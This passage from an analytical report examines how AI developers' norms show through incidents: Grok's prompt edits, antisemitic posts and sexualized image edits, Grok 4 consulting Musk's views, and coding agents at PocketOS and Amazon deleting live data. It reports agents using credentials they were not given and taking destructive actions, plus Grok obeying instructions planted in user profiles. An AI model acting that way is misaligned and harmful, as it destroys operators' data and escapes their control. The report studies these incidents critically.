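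The edit of 6 July may also have made Grok more vulnerable to hostile posts, a possibility few reports mentioned. In *No, Grok, No*, Mowshowitz quotes Wyatt Walls, who tests language models, as saying that this large edit removed warnings to be cautious about posts on X and web search results. If he is right, Grok's antisemitic posts had two contributing causes: the public edit, which removed a protection against hostile posts, and the old instructions to imitate such posts.

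### Whether a prompt could do this at all

Some critics doubted that a prompt alone could have caused the posts. Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, argued that a small prompt change can't push other companies' models into Nazism, and that if one did this to Grok, xAI had taken a much looser approach to safety when it built the model. Mowshowitz was "very confident" that adding the public line to the prompts of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would not have caused anything similar. He thought further training of the model was the most likely cause. He wrote before xAI had disclosed the old instructions, so his argument applies directly only to the public ones.

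xAI insisted that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model". Musk came close to contradicting this on the day of the apology. He wrote that he had spent hours trying to avoid both left-wing answers and MechaHitler by editing the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". He may have meant Grok's political leanings in general rather than the cause of the posts on 8 July. Still, he was describing a model whose faults a prompt could not fully correct.

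The private version of Grok offers some support for xAI's explanation. Mowshowitz reported that by all accounts only the public account had gone wrong, and the broadcaster KEYT noted that users could still talk to Grok privately after xAI froze the account. If both versions ran on the same model, the model alone can't have been the cause, but they may have run on different models. Read's *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?* relays a suggestion from Walls that xAI had quietly put Grok 4 on X before its release. The evidence was a reply in which the account answered a question about Jeffrey Epstein as if it were Musk.

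The old instructions probably triggered the worst posts, since the dates match and the private version seems to have been unaffected. They probably did so much harm because xAI had not trained the model to resist them. This weakens the implication in xAI's explanation that it puts core values above engagement. A company can state that priority in its prompt, but if three lines of retired text can reverse it, the company has not built it very firmly into the model.

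### The line xAI removed and restored

By 11 July xAI had removed the "politically incorrect" line from Grok 3's prompt, so Willison was surprised to find it in the prompt of Grok 4, released two days earlier. Either xAI meant to remove the line only from the product under criticism, or it overlooked Grok 4.

Reports differ on when xAI restored the line. The Decoder's summary of the Times analysis gives 15 July. But The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports that the line was in the revised prompts xAI published around the time of the apology. That version had a stricter condition, requiring such claims to rest on "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims". The two reports may describe different Grok products or successive edits. Either way, xAI had restored the line within about a week of the posts.

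The removal alone is weak evidence of what xAI wanted. Its engineers may have suspected the same line as the reporters and removed it as a precaution while they investigated. They may also have removed it because news reports were quoting it. Both explanations also fit xAI's decision to restore the line, since xAI ended up blaming other lines and the news coverage eventually died down.

Restoring the line is much stronger evidence of xAI's intent than adding it, because xAI might not have foreseen the trouble at first. It restored the line knowing that much of the press blamed that sentence for Grok's praise of Hitler. By then, Turkey had blocked some of Grok's content for insulting its president, and Poland had said it would report xAI to the European Commission. A company indifferent to the line would have left it out. xAI evidently wanted Grok to make claims that many people find offensive,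 provided that Grok could support them.

The new condition about evidence would rule out arguing from a handful of surnames, as Grok had done in its antisemitic posts. xAI also told Grok to treat the views of X users as biased, where the 6 July line had mentioned only the media. If a user tried to force a partisan answer to a subjective political question, Grok could now ignore the user's restrictions and give a non-partisan answer. These edits put part of the priority from xAI's apology into the prompt, because they set out when Grok should stop going along with the user.

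### Grok 4 looks up Musk's opinions

The new model, Grok 4, had a different problem: it sometimes searched for Musk's views when users asked for its opinion on a controversial subject. The data scientist Jeremy Howard documented this first, and MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025) reports that 54 of the 64 citations in one answer about Israel and Palestine referred to Musk's views.

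Willison paid for an account and saw the same behavior on his first attempt. As Willison (2025), in *Grok*, describes, he asked which side Grok supported in that conflict and told it to answer in one word. Grok displayed a summary of its reasoning:

1. It noted that it had no personal opinions and that the question was controversial.
2. It searched the web for Musk's stance on the conflict.
3. It searched X for Musk's posts that mentioned Israel, Palestine, Gaza or Hamas.
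4. It noted that his stance could provide context "given his influence".
5. It answered "Israel".

Grok's response varied with the wording of the question and between runs. When Willison asked whom "one" should support, Grok searched more broadly and produced a long comparison of the arguments. When another user asked the original question, Grok searched for its own earlier statements instead of Musk's views and answered "Palestine". According to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025), Grok also searched for Musk's views when asked about abortion and immigration, but not when asked about the best type of mango.

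No published instruction told Grok to do this. Its prompt told it to look for sources representing all sides of a controversial question. The published prompts were weaker evidence than they would have been a week earlier, because the account on X had just run for 16 hours on instructions missing from them. Willison instead got Grok 4 to print its system prompt and the instructions for its search tool, and found no mention of Musk in either. The model could have left something out, though it did print a line telling it not to mention its guidelines unless a user asked.

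Willison's best guess was that the model had connected the facts that xAI built it and that Musk owned xAI. Read suggested that it might have counted Musk among the "stakeholders" whose views it had been prompted to represent. On 15 July, xAI gave an explanation close to Willison's, saying that Grok had reasoned that an AI has no opinion, then looked up what xAI or Musk had said to "align itself with the company".

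### A rule written because of a mishap

xAI responded in two steps. By 13 July it had added a note to the prompt about questions that ask for Grok's own preferences. The note said that forming these from the public statements of Musk or xAI was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI", and that a fix to the model was in the works. Two days later xAI replaced this description of the problem with an order, which Willison (2025) quotes in full. Grok's responses "must stem from your independent analysis", and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

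This is the clearest case of a developer writing down a norm because of a mishap. Before Grok 4's release, its public instructions didn't cover whether it should follow its owner's opinions, probably because nobody at xAI expected it to look them up. Within a week, xAI had written a rule that named the owner and had called the behavior contrary to its policy. Readers therefore don't have to infer xAI's disapproval from the fix, as they do with Replit's separate databases.

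xAI had commercial reasons to act quickly too. On 14 July it had announced contracts with the US government, including the Defense Department, according to MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated*. Willison had told the Associated Press that people who build software on a model don't want surprises like these. But to end the embarrassment, xAI could simply have blocked searches of Musk's account. The rule it wrote was broader, since it also covered the company's own views and Grok's past statements.

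But the rule applies only to the model, and Musk could still influence Grok's answers through the people who edit its prompt. In June he complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media" when it described right-wing violence as deadlier than left-wing violence, and promised a fix. Under the 6 July prompt, Grok gave an answer more to his liking.

The Times found the same pattern more widely. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) quotes the newspaper's finding that, by 11 July, xAI's updates had moved more than half of Grok's answers to the right. About a third, mostly on social issues, had moved to the left, so xAI's control was far from complete. A business version of Grok without these prompts gave much more neutral answers to the same questions. xAI seems to have objected to Grok consulting Musk on its own initiative, while continuing to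 steer Grok's politics in directions he had asked for.

### Whether the rule lasted

The rule took effect at first. MediaPost found the line in the published prompt after xAI's announcement, alongside the instruction about politically incorrect claims. The newsletter AiNews reported that in recent tests Grok no longer used Musk's posts as a central reference, but it did not say who ran them. The report is weak evidence because it also says the old prompt contained language favoring Musk's views, which contradicts what Willison found.

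xAI soon had to strengthen a related instruction. When users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web, found the jokes about MechaHitler and took the name from them. xAI told it on 15 July to ignore outside sources about its own identity and to avoid searching in such cases, and later added the words "even when asked". The first version had presumably failed when users told Grok to search anyway.

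Readers can't tell how long xAI kept the rule about independent analysis, or whether newer models receive it, because the company has apparently stopped updating its public prompts. xAI also does not seem to have announced that it finished the promised fix to the model. If it did, the line may have become unnecessary, and removing it would not mean that xAI had changed its mind. Outsiders can still test the behavior by asking a current Grok model Willison's question and looking at what it searches for. They would need to repeat the test many times, because even in July 2025 the question did not always lead Grok to search for Musk's views.

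## Grok in 2026: public pledges compared with later conduct and court claims

In late December 2025, users of X began asking Grok to alter photographs of real women and children by removing their clothes, putting them in bikinis or posing them sexually. Grok posted the results publicly. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok shared at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women, a minimum that The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, reached separately.

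After the prompt incidents of 2025, outsiders had to infer most of xAI's rules from its explanations. In 2026, Musk's companies announced a fairly specific rule about photographs of real people, and journalists could check whether Grok followed it.

Grok typically refused to make nude images but agreed to show people in revealing clothes, according to a Washington Post report cited in *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. This existing limit depended on how much of the body an image showed, and apparently not on whether the person in the photograph had agreed, so it allowed a user to request an image of a colleague in a bikini.

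### Musk's reaction and X's first statement

Musk at first treated the trend as a joke. Techdirt, a technology blog, reports that he had Grok put his own head on a picture of the actor Ben Affleck in a bikini, and called the result "perfect". He chose to appear in that picture himself, so it is weak evidence of what he thought about edits to strangers. His early defense of the tool is better evidence. He argued that users could generate whatever they liked within the law, according to Social Media Today, and NYU Stern's *The Grok Nudify Controversy* (2026) quotes him calling efforts to stop the images an "excuse for censorship".

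As reports about children accumulated, Musk warned that people who used Grok in this way would "suffer consequences". X's safety account made its first official statement on 3 January, after nearly a week of criticism, and promised to remove illegal content and act against the users responsible. Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) notes that X neither apologized nor announced a change to Grok.

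Musk and X had both warned users not to ask for illegal images, but neither had yet said that Grok should refuse to make them.

### The apology that xAI did not write

On 28 December, Grok made and posted an image of two young girls in sexualized clothing. A later post from its account expressed deep regret, called the image "a failure in safeguards" and said that xAI was reviewing the matter. Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) explains that Grok produced this text because a user asked for it, and that xAI itself stayed silent for days. Many readers nevertheless believed that the company had apologized.

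On 2 January, Grok also posted the opposite, dismissing the complaints with "It's just pixels" and advising people who could not handle innovation to log off. 512 Pixels' *Grok Gleefully Makes Heinous Content* cites Ars Technica's Kyle Orland, who explained that a user had told Grok further up the thread to "issue a defiant non-apology".

Many news outlets reported Grok's apologetic response as if someone responsible had issued it. User Mag cites a Reuters headline that attributed an explanation about "safeguard lapses" to Grok, and lists The Hill, Newsweek and The Guardian among the outlets that quoted Grok as apologizing. Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* (2026) objected that some outlets had also reported that Grok was "fixing" its safeguards. Readers who trusted these headlines would have thought xAI had admitted the problem and fixed it, but at that point the company had done neither.

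xAI had issued its real apology of July 2025 from the same account, so the account name doesn't show who is speaking. But the January text was a reply to a user's request, as anyone could have seen by scrolling up the thread.

### Three restrictions and how well they held

| Date in January 2026 | Measure | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| 3 January | X threatens users who make illegal images | Grok's own behavior |
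| 9 January | X limits Grok's image editing to paying users | The same edits, for subscribers |
| Later in the month | X announces technical measures to stop Grok from editing photographs of real people into revealing clothes | Other ways of reaching the same tool, and indirect wording |

Limiting access to paying users is poor evidence of a rule about consent, because such a rule would not exempt subscribers. Futurism notes that subscribers could still have Grok undress people in images, and that Grok's website went on producing graphic images for free. The limit may have deterred some misuse, since subscribers are easier to identify, but it also gave people a reason to subscribe.

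The last measure did set a rule for Grok that was stricter than its earlier limit on nudity. X adopted it under pressure. Malaysia and Indonesia had announced temporary bans, and more than 30 US attorneys general wrote to xAI that month. According to the Maryland Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Brown Demands Action from xAI*, they wanted Grok to be unable to make nonconsensual intimate images and X users to control whether Grok could edit their content. The second demand would have made edits depend on the user's consent, whereas X's rule banned one kind of edit for everybody, which is simpler to enforce.

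The pledge was only partly enforced. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* found that the safeguards blocked some of the more obvious requests but creative wording got around them. Social Media Today reports that Reuters could still get Grok to generate fake nudes in early February.

In June, WIRED's *Grok Is Still Hosting Sexualized Deepfakes of Famous Women* (2026) reported that public creations from Grok Imagine, xAI's image and video generator, included full nudity, sex acts, and celebrities and at least one politician held captive by a giant man. InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026), a Ukrainian summary, adds that some of the pictures were stylized while others looked like photographs. After WIRED asked about the material, some of it became unavailable, and X deleted some posts for breaking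 its rules.

Those deletions suggest that the companies considered the material forbidden. They also suggest that the companies hadn't looked hard for it, since a magazine found dozens of examples on a public website five months after the pledge. Not all of the findings breached the January rule, because it covered edits to photographs and not wholly generated pictures of famous women.

xAI had also given itself a difficult filtering problem. Musk had said that Grok could allow nudity at the level of an R-rated film, so its filters had to tell a fictional adult from a real one, whereas a company that bans all nudity doesn't need to make that distinction. A sincere company could fail at this. But xAI chose to offer the feature, and Canada's privacy commissioner thought it should have prepared better. In preliminary findings that InternetUA reports, the commissioner said xAI might have broken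 federal privacy law by not building in safeguards from the start, and had seen no evidence that the new limits worked.

The rule for users was enforced more strongly. *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes* (Moon, 2026) reports that in July xAI sued a man it accused of using Grok to make sexualized images of adults and children. According to Techdirt, police have also arrested several people for making abuse material with Grok, in some cases after reports from X. This supports the view that xAI wanted to stop such users. The suit also served xAI's interests, because xAI was itself a defendant over the same kind of images and could present the user as the wrongdoer by suing him.

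### What the lawsuits claim about decisions inside xAI

Public statements seldom reveal who inside a company objected to a decision. Lawsuits may, because former employees and state investigators have reason to describe such objections, though also to describe them in a way that helps their case. None of the claims below has been tested at trial.

Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, sued xAI and its parent company SpaceX in California in June 2026, claiming that xAI fired him for trying to put safeguards on Grok. According to Kim, whose account appears in a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal, *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), Musk expected the company to carry out appropriate safety testing, but Kim's supervisor, the cofounder Jimmy Ba, flouted Musk's directives and rejected the safeguards Kim proposed. He says Ba then fired him in September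 2025, shortly before he was due to give the company's leaders a presentation on AI safety. xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to Reuters.

If Kim is right, xAI's top leadership had a norm in favor of testing, and a senior manager did not apply it. xAI had not hinted at such a split in any public statement. But this account also helps Kim's case, since a dismissal looks worse if the employee was doing what the owner wanted.

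The suit provides little evidence about the image edits. By Kim's own account, xAI dismissed him about three months before the edits began, so he can't have seen from the inside how the company handled them. InternetUA wrote in June that xAI had dismissed him a few days earlier, which would place the dismissal well after the scandal.

Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies on 23 November 2026 under state consumer protection laws. Rankin (2026) reports in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, written for the Associated Press, that both suits draw heavily on press investigations. A complaint that only repeats a news story adds no new evidence.

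The most useful passage in Virginia's suit concerns Grok's system prompt, which xAI had published. According to the suit, the prompt included an instruction to "assume good intent" and a statement that words such as "teenage" or "girl" do not necessarily imply that someone is underage, and it put minimal restrictions on sexual content. These lines are better evidence of the conduct xAI intended than anything it said in January, because xAI wrote them to guide the model rather than to address the public's reaction to a scandal. They suggest that xAI wanted Grok to give users the benefit of the doubt, which is reasonable when someone requests a story about a 19-year-old but dangerous when the request involves a photograph of a girl whose age Grok can only guess. Virginia chose the lines that help its case, so a fair reading requires the rest of the prompt, including anything it said about children.

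Virginia goes further and calls the weak safeguards "not a failure but a feature". It also alleges that X misled the public in January, because users could still make the images through Grok's separate app and website. The developer, which has renamed itself SpaceX Super Intelligence, replied that sexual content involving minors is "abhorrent" and that explicit images of real people made without their consent have no place in Grok. It said it had promptly tightened its protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool.

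That reply comes closest to stating the consent rule that was missing at the start. However, it covers "explicit" images, and many of the January edits put people in bikinis. The company may consider those explicit too, but it did not say so.

New Mexico sued Musk personally, along with several of his companies, on 1 December 2026. In its 83-page complaint, the state alleges that Grok "has created and provided" child sexual abuse material to users in New Mexico, including material that shows real children who live there (quoted in MadRobot, *New Mexico sues Elon Musk and xAI over Grok child abuse images*, 2026). The state also alleges that xAI's staff, its testers and Grok users told the company and Musk more than once that the chatbot tended to make such images, sometimes without being asked, and that managers dismissed the warnings (summarized in Faisal, *New Mexico Sues Elon Musk and xAI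 Over Grok Images of Children*, 2026). Musk, xAI and SpaceX had not commented in the initial reports.

What those warnings show depends on when staff gave them. According to Virginia, xAI opened image generation and editing to all users in December 2025. If staff had warned about sexualized images of children before then, xAI released the feature knowing the risk, and its talk of bad actors finding loopholes would be hard to believe. If the warnings came in January, they show only that xAI was slow to act on a problem already in the news. MadRobot reports that New Mexico alleges "years of warnings", but Bot Mutiny's *New Mexico Sues Musk and xAI Over Grok* (2026) notes that the state's press release gives no dates for them.

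The state is asking for $5,000 for each willful violation of its Unfair Practices Act. Proof that managers ignored a warning would help show that a violation was willful, so the state has a financial reason to stress such warnings.

New Mexico and Kim also describe Musk differently. Kim says Musk wanted safety testing and a subordinate refused it, while New Mexico says Musk was among those who received warnings that were not acted on. Both could be true of different periods. But New Mexico is suing Musk and Kim is not, so each describes him in the way that suits their case. Internal messages could resolve this if a court orders the companies to produce them, and they would be much better evidence of xAI's norms than either complaint.

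### False accusations from users' profiles, August 2026

In August 2026, Grok repeated provocative claims from X users' profiles as its own. It falsely accused Musk of viewing child sexual abuse material and then called for somebody to kill him, according to InternetUA's summary of a Futurism report.

When Grok obeys instructions in a user's profile, it looks like prompt injection, since a profile should only tell Grok whom it is talking to. xAI had deleted Grok's instruction to match a thread's tone after the antisemitic posts of July 2025, but that would not necessarily stop Grok from obeying a profile.

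The word "glitch" apparently came from Grok. The IBTimes UK headline *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026) attributes the phrase to the chatbot, and InternetUA also reports that Grok gave this explanation when a user asked for one. The explanation is probably correct, because the profiles reportedly contained the claims that Grok repeated. Grok's own statement adds almost no evidence, as with the apology in January.

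xAI does not seem to have explained the episode or announced a fix. It may have repaired the fault quietly, for instance by no longer passing profiles to the model, or by telling the model to treat them only as information. Its silence can hardly mean that it found the posts acceptable, since they called for the death of its own founder.

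## When several parties share the blame: the PocketOS deletion and Amazon's outages

xAI trains Grok, writes its prompt and runs it on a social network with the same owner, so there is little doubt whose wishes a change to Grok reflects. Responsibility for coding agents is usually more scattered. When one of them deleted the database of a small company called PocketOS in April 2026, one company had made the model, another had made the harness, and a third ran the servers. PocketOS itself had left a powerful credential where the agent could find it. Each of the four could fix part of the problem without taking a view on what the others should have done.

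### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS sells software that car rental businesses use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Jer Crane, wrote about the accident on X the next day. Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, gives this account of Friday 24 April:

1. The agent was Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a rehearsal copy of the app where developers test changes.
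2. It ran into mismatched credentials and decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database.
3. It looked for an API token, a kind of password that lets a program give orders to an online service, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains.
4. With the token, it sent one deletion request to Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's software and data.
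5. The request erased the production volume along with the backups that Railway kept in it. This took nine seconds.

On Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from businesses that no longer had a record of their bookings. PocketOS went back to a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day rebuilding reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails. He published his post before the data was restored. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that by Sunday Crane had reached Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, whose team restored the data within 30 minutes.

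Some later accounts name the wrong cloud provider. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, writes that the agent found a key to AWS, Amazon's cloud service, and that it went looking for the backups after deleting the database. Smith was interviewing the head of a security company that manages such keys. Crane and Railway both say the key was for Railway, as does AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469*. The error about the backups is more misleading because it makes it sound as if the agent meant to destroy the data. Crane says that a single request deleted everything and that the agent had guessed it would affect only staging.

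### Five rules and four companies

Several different rules would each have prevented the loss or made it easy to reverse:

| Rule | Who could have enforced it | Known change after the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Do not use credentials you were not given | Anthropic in training, Cursor in the harness, PocketOS by storing the token elsewhere | None from Anthropic or Cursor |
| Ask before deleting | Cursor with an approval box, Railway with a confirmation step | None from Cursor, while Railway chose a delay instead |
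| Delay deletions so that people can undo them | Railway | Railway waits 48 hours before it erases a volume |
| Keep backups apart from the data | Railway and PocketOS | Railway also delays the deletion of backups |
| Limit what each token can do | Railway and PocketOS | Railway promised to make the choice of token clearer |

Railway changed the most. It already gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion made on its website, but deletions that a program requested directly were immediate and permanent. On 28 April, Abdelwahab announced in the company's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that the delay now applied to both. *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), Railway's note to customers, tied the change to the PocketOS deletion and said that "an overeager agent" could no longer wipe out data with one request. Google's engineers made no such link when they rewrote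 Gemini CLI's prompt.

Railway had adopted this norm before the accident. In an earlier post about how Railway handles deletions, Abdelwahab showed a simplified piece of the code with the comment "Default to delayed deletion". The direct route was a leftover that the company had not updated to match. The fix was still in place in August, when a customer asked Railway to erase a volume at once in the support thread *Detached volume cannot be deleted* (2026), and its support bot replied that the 48-hour window "cannot be shortened".

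This is about as strong as evidence of a norm gets, but the norm concerns Railway's own service. The delay applies equally to agents, faulty scripts and tired engineers. Abdelwahab describes how agents go wrong, such as by drifting from what they were asked to do, but adds that none of this is "a knock on agents". He doesn't say that the agent should have left the token alone. We learn more about the conduct Railway wants from the design of its own agent, which holds back every destructive operation until the user has reviewed it, though Abdelwahab presents this as an existing feature.

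Railway and Crane disagree about the token. Crane wrote that every Railway token is "effectively root", or able to do anything. Abdelwahab replied that customers could already restrict a token to one workspace, project or environment, though he conceded that the process of creating one did not make the right choice obvious. Both have a point, because Railway's restrictions mostly limit where a token works, and Crane also wanted to limit what it can do there. Even if he had created a token only for the production environment, to manage its domains, it might still have been able to delete the production volume.

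Cooper also used the occasion to promote a product called Guardrails, which he called "very topical". According to Abdelwahab, its two available policies restrict public web addresses and public network connections. Neither would have stopped the deletion. Cooper told ABC News that the other improvements Railway was discussing with Crane had all been in development before the accident, so they are weak evidence of what Railway learned from it.

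**Cursor** had two chances to stop the agent, the first of which was an instruction. Asked to explain itself, the agent quoted a rule against running "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asked for them. Crane says this matches both Cursor's documented prompt and his own project rules. The agent confessed to breaking the rule, but read literally, the rule did not cover deleting a Railway volume, which is not a Git command. The project rules may have been broader. In ServiceNow's *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue*, an interviewer who was shown the rules file by Crane says it prohibited destructive commands in general, though this could be a paraphrase of the line about Git.

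The harness was the other place where the deletion could have been stopped. The agent sent its request through an ordinary terminal command, and Cursor can either ask the user to approve such commands or run them automatically. Crane does not say which setting he used. In *Production Data Loss Incident Caused by Cursor Agent Shell Command*, a forum thread about a different customer, someone who appears to be on Cursor's staff asks about this setting and recommends turning automatic running off. That advice puts much of the burden on the user, but the same person also says engineers are working on better guardrails.

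Crane's complaint against Cursor is partly about its advertising. He quotes its documentation as describing "Destructive Guardrails" that can stop commands that might destroy a production environment. A company that advertises this presumably thinks its agent should not destroy one unasked. But Cursor is not known to have responded publicly to the PocketOS case, and the ABC News story included no comment from Cursor or Anthropic.

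**Anthropic** is the only one of the four with a published specification, and it had recognized the underlying fault before the accident. The American Bazaar reports that Opus 4.6 had, in testing, used a GitHub access token that was not its own and used a Slack token to reach systems it was not supposed to use. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* reports that Anthropic had also found the model was sometimes too eager in coding work and took risky actions without asking. In the model's February 2026 system card, Anthropic classed ignoring a user's explicit constraints as inappropriate behavior and warned that its tests were bound to miss some very rare failures.

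The clearest evidence that anyone wanted the agent to leave other people's credentials alone comes from tests Anthropic ran before releasing the model, months before the agent used Crane's token. Anthropic's reported remedy was to change the prompts in Claude Code, its own harness. That change would not have helped a customer using the model through Cursor.

Anthropic was also testing for something close to the PocketOS accident. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, includes a test of destructive actions in production. Mythos Preview failed 0.8% of the time, compared with 25% for Opus 4.5. Since Anthropic counts such actions as failures, it evidently does not think that a token with broad permissions makes them acceptable.

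PocketOS had kept the token in a file the agent could read. Crane says he would never have stored it there if he had known what the token could do. The Daily WTF, a site that collects software blunders, faulted Railway for issuing such tokens and Crane for keeping one in his code. Crane directed his demands mainly at his suppliers. The first was that no service should delete data without a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as a text message to the owner.

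### Reading one company's fix as another's rule

Writers can easily credit the wrong company with a fix. Leib calls Cursor "Railway's AI code editor", though the two companies are separate, and says "Cursor now uses" safeguards that Railway introduced. A reader would conclude that Cursor, which made the agent, had responded to the deletion, but only Railway, which owned the servers, had done so.

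Replit's separation of databases was easier to interpret than Railway's delay on deletions, because Replit both ran the agent and protected the data. Railway would have had good reason to delay deletions even if Cursor and Anthropic had thought their agent behaved perfectly. Once Railway had made the deletion reversible, Cursor and Anthropic were under less pressure to comment, so their silence is even harder to interpret than usual.

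Cooper's first reaction shows how much the parties' assumptions differed. According to Crane, Cooper replied that the deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible" and that Railway had evals, or automated tests, for this. Abdelwahab mentions such tests only for Railway's own agent. Crane was using another company's agent, which called the old route directly with a valid token.

### Amazon's outages

Amazon launched its coding agent, Kiro, in July 2025. It also employs engineers who use Kiro and owns the servers they work on. In February 2026, the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* cited four people familiar with the matter who said that AWS engineers had let Kiro make changes to a live system in mid-December. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Employees also described an earlier disruption, which three of them linked to another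 Amazon tool, Q Developer.

A second dispute followed in March, when Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in a week. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, relays reports that staff had written in an internal document that "GenAI-assisted changes" were a factor, and that somebody deleted the phrase before the meeting to discuss it.

| | December 2025 | March 2026 |
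|---|---|---|
| What failed | A tool that shows AWS customers their costs, in one region, for 13 hours | Amazon's shopping site, including its checkout for about six hours |
| What the AI reportedly did | Kiro deleted an environment in order to rebuild it | A tool gave an engineer wrong advice, drawn from an outdated internal wiki |
| What Amazon blamed | A user's misconfigured access | A user's error, which its systems allowed to spread |
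| What Amazon says it changed | Mandatory peer review for access to production, and staff training | Internal guidance |
| What Amazon denies | That a second event affected AWS | That AI-written code was involved, or that engineers using AI need new approvals |

Amazon's denials are narrower than they first appear. It told the Financial Times that "in both instances" the cause was user error, then in its public rebuttal called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Both statements can be true only if there was a second event that did not count as affecting AWS. Amazon had said that the second event did not affect a "customer facing" service.

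In March, Amazon wrote that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools, but it was referring to a single week of outages. The deleted phrase reportedly described a pattern going back to the third quarter of 2025. Amazon may have removed the phrase because it was wrong or because it was embarrassing, and we can't tell which from the March statement because it covers a different period.

Reports also conflict about what Amazon then required of its engineers. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* reports that junior and mid-level engineers needed a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that they did not. According to Roytburg, CNBC saw a note in which Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible, promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shopping site.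 The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* describes a wider campaign. Most of these reports would be compatible if Amazon slowed down all risky changes without writing a rule about AI. Treadwell also acknowledged that safeguards for the use of generative AI were not yet fully established, so at least one senior executive thought AI needed its own safeguards.

### Denying that the agent was at fault and restricting it anyway

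Amazon maintained that December's outage was "not AI" and then made peer review mandatory for production access. These positions are consistent, since a factory can fence off a machine that worked as its makers designed it because people kept getting too close. The review requirement also applies to engineers who use no AI, which fits Amazon's claim that any tool or manual action could have caused the same problem.

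The claim still leaves out one of the two causes. Kiro could not have deleted the environment if its access had been narrower, but even with broad access it would have done no harm if it had chosen a more cautious repair. Amazon called the broad access an error and did not discuss Kiro's choice of repair. Amazon also argued that a person could have made the same mistake, and Gizmodo replied that no person had.

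Amazon's explanation also confuses whether the agent asks for approval with what the engineer's account can do. Amazon said that Kiro requests authorization by default before taking any action, and that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". An engineer with excessive access would still see Kiro's request before it deleted anything, unless somebody had turned the requests off. Amazon has not said whether Kiro requested authorization. If it did and the engineer agreed, "user error" is a fair description. If it did not, the case looks much more like the Google Antigravity incident, where a user had allowed commands to run without approval but never wanted the one that erased the drives.

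Amazon had commercial reasons to prefer an explanation based on access. It sells Kiro to other companies, and it had set a target for 80% of its own developers to use AI for coding at least weekly. Blaming the user also carried less risk than usual, because the user was an Amazon employee rather than a customer who might leave.

The best clue to Amazon's norms may be a passing remark by employees, who told the Financial Times that the company treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer and gave them the same permissions. They also said that engineers normally needed a second person's approval for such changes, but that nobody had required it in these two cases. If that is right, Amazon expected the agent's work to get the same check as a person's but failed to enforce this. Peer review closes that gap, but it doesn't show whether Amazon thinks an agent with permission to delete a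 live environment should ever choose to do so.

The March incident shows a limit of this remedy. There was already a person between the AI tool and the shopping site, and that person believed the tool's advice. Roytburg quotes Amazon as saying that "an agent" had inferred the bad advice, while the statement on Amazon's website now attributes it to "an AI tool". Either way, the useful rule would be to check that a source is current before relying on it. That rule could apply to the tool, the engineer or whoever maintains the wiki. Amazon says it updated its guidance, which suggests that it meant the rule for its staff.

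### The case for holding the operator responsible

A company that blames permissions shifts attention from a rule for the agent, "Do not delete a live system to fix a fault", to a rule for the person who sets it up, "Do not give an agent access that you would not want it to use". A developer that adopts only the second rule never has to say how its agent should use the access it gets.

There is still a good argument for the second rule. The operator knows which database is live, which files hold passwords and how much damage a mistake would do, while Anthropic and Cursor can't see any of this before the work begins. Narrow access also protects against careless staff and thieves, and it works even when the model's judgment fails. ServiceNow, which sells software for controlling agents, reports that the most common reaction online to Crane's story was some version of "You are responsible for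 your system."

Some users accept a share of the blame. Alexey Grigorev, an engineer, lost the live version of his course website to Claude Code after a setup mistake on a new laptop led the agent to treat the real system as disposable. He wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" by letting it carry out the changes from start to finish (Nolan, 2026, *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*). Claude Code let users decide when it had to ask for permission, so Grigorev could have kept that requirement in place.

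The argument is weaker when operators don't know what access they have granted. Crane thought he had a token for managing domains, and Railway admits that its own steps led customers towards the broadest kind. Amazon's engineer had more access than Amazon expected, even though the company sells access controls. Operators can be held to limits they chose, but in both cases the limit was missing because nobody had noticed how broad the access was. A rule that the agent must ask before using a stray token or deleting a live environment would still have helped, because it would have given the operator a chance to find out.

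## A comparison: mishaps at developers that publish their rules

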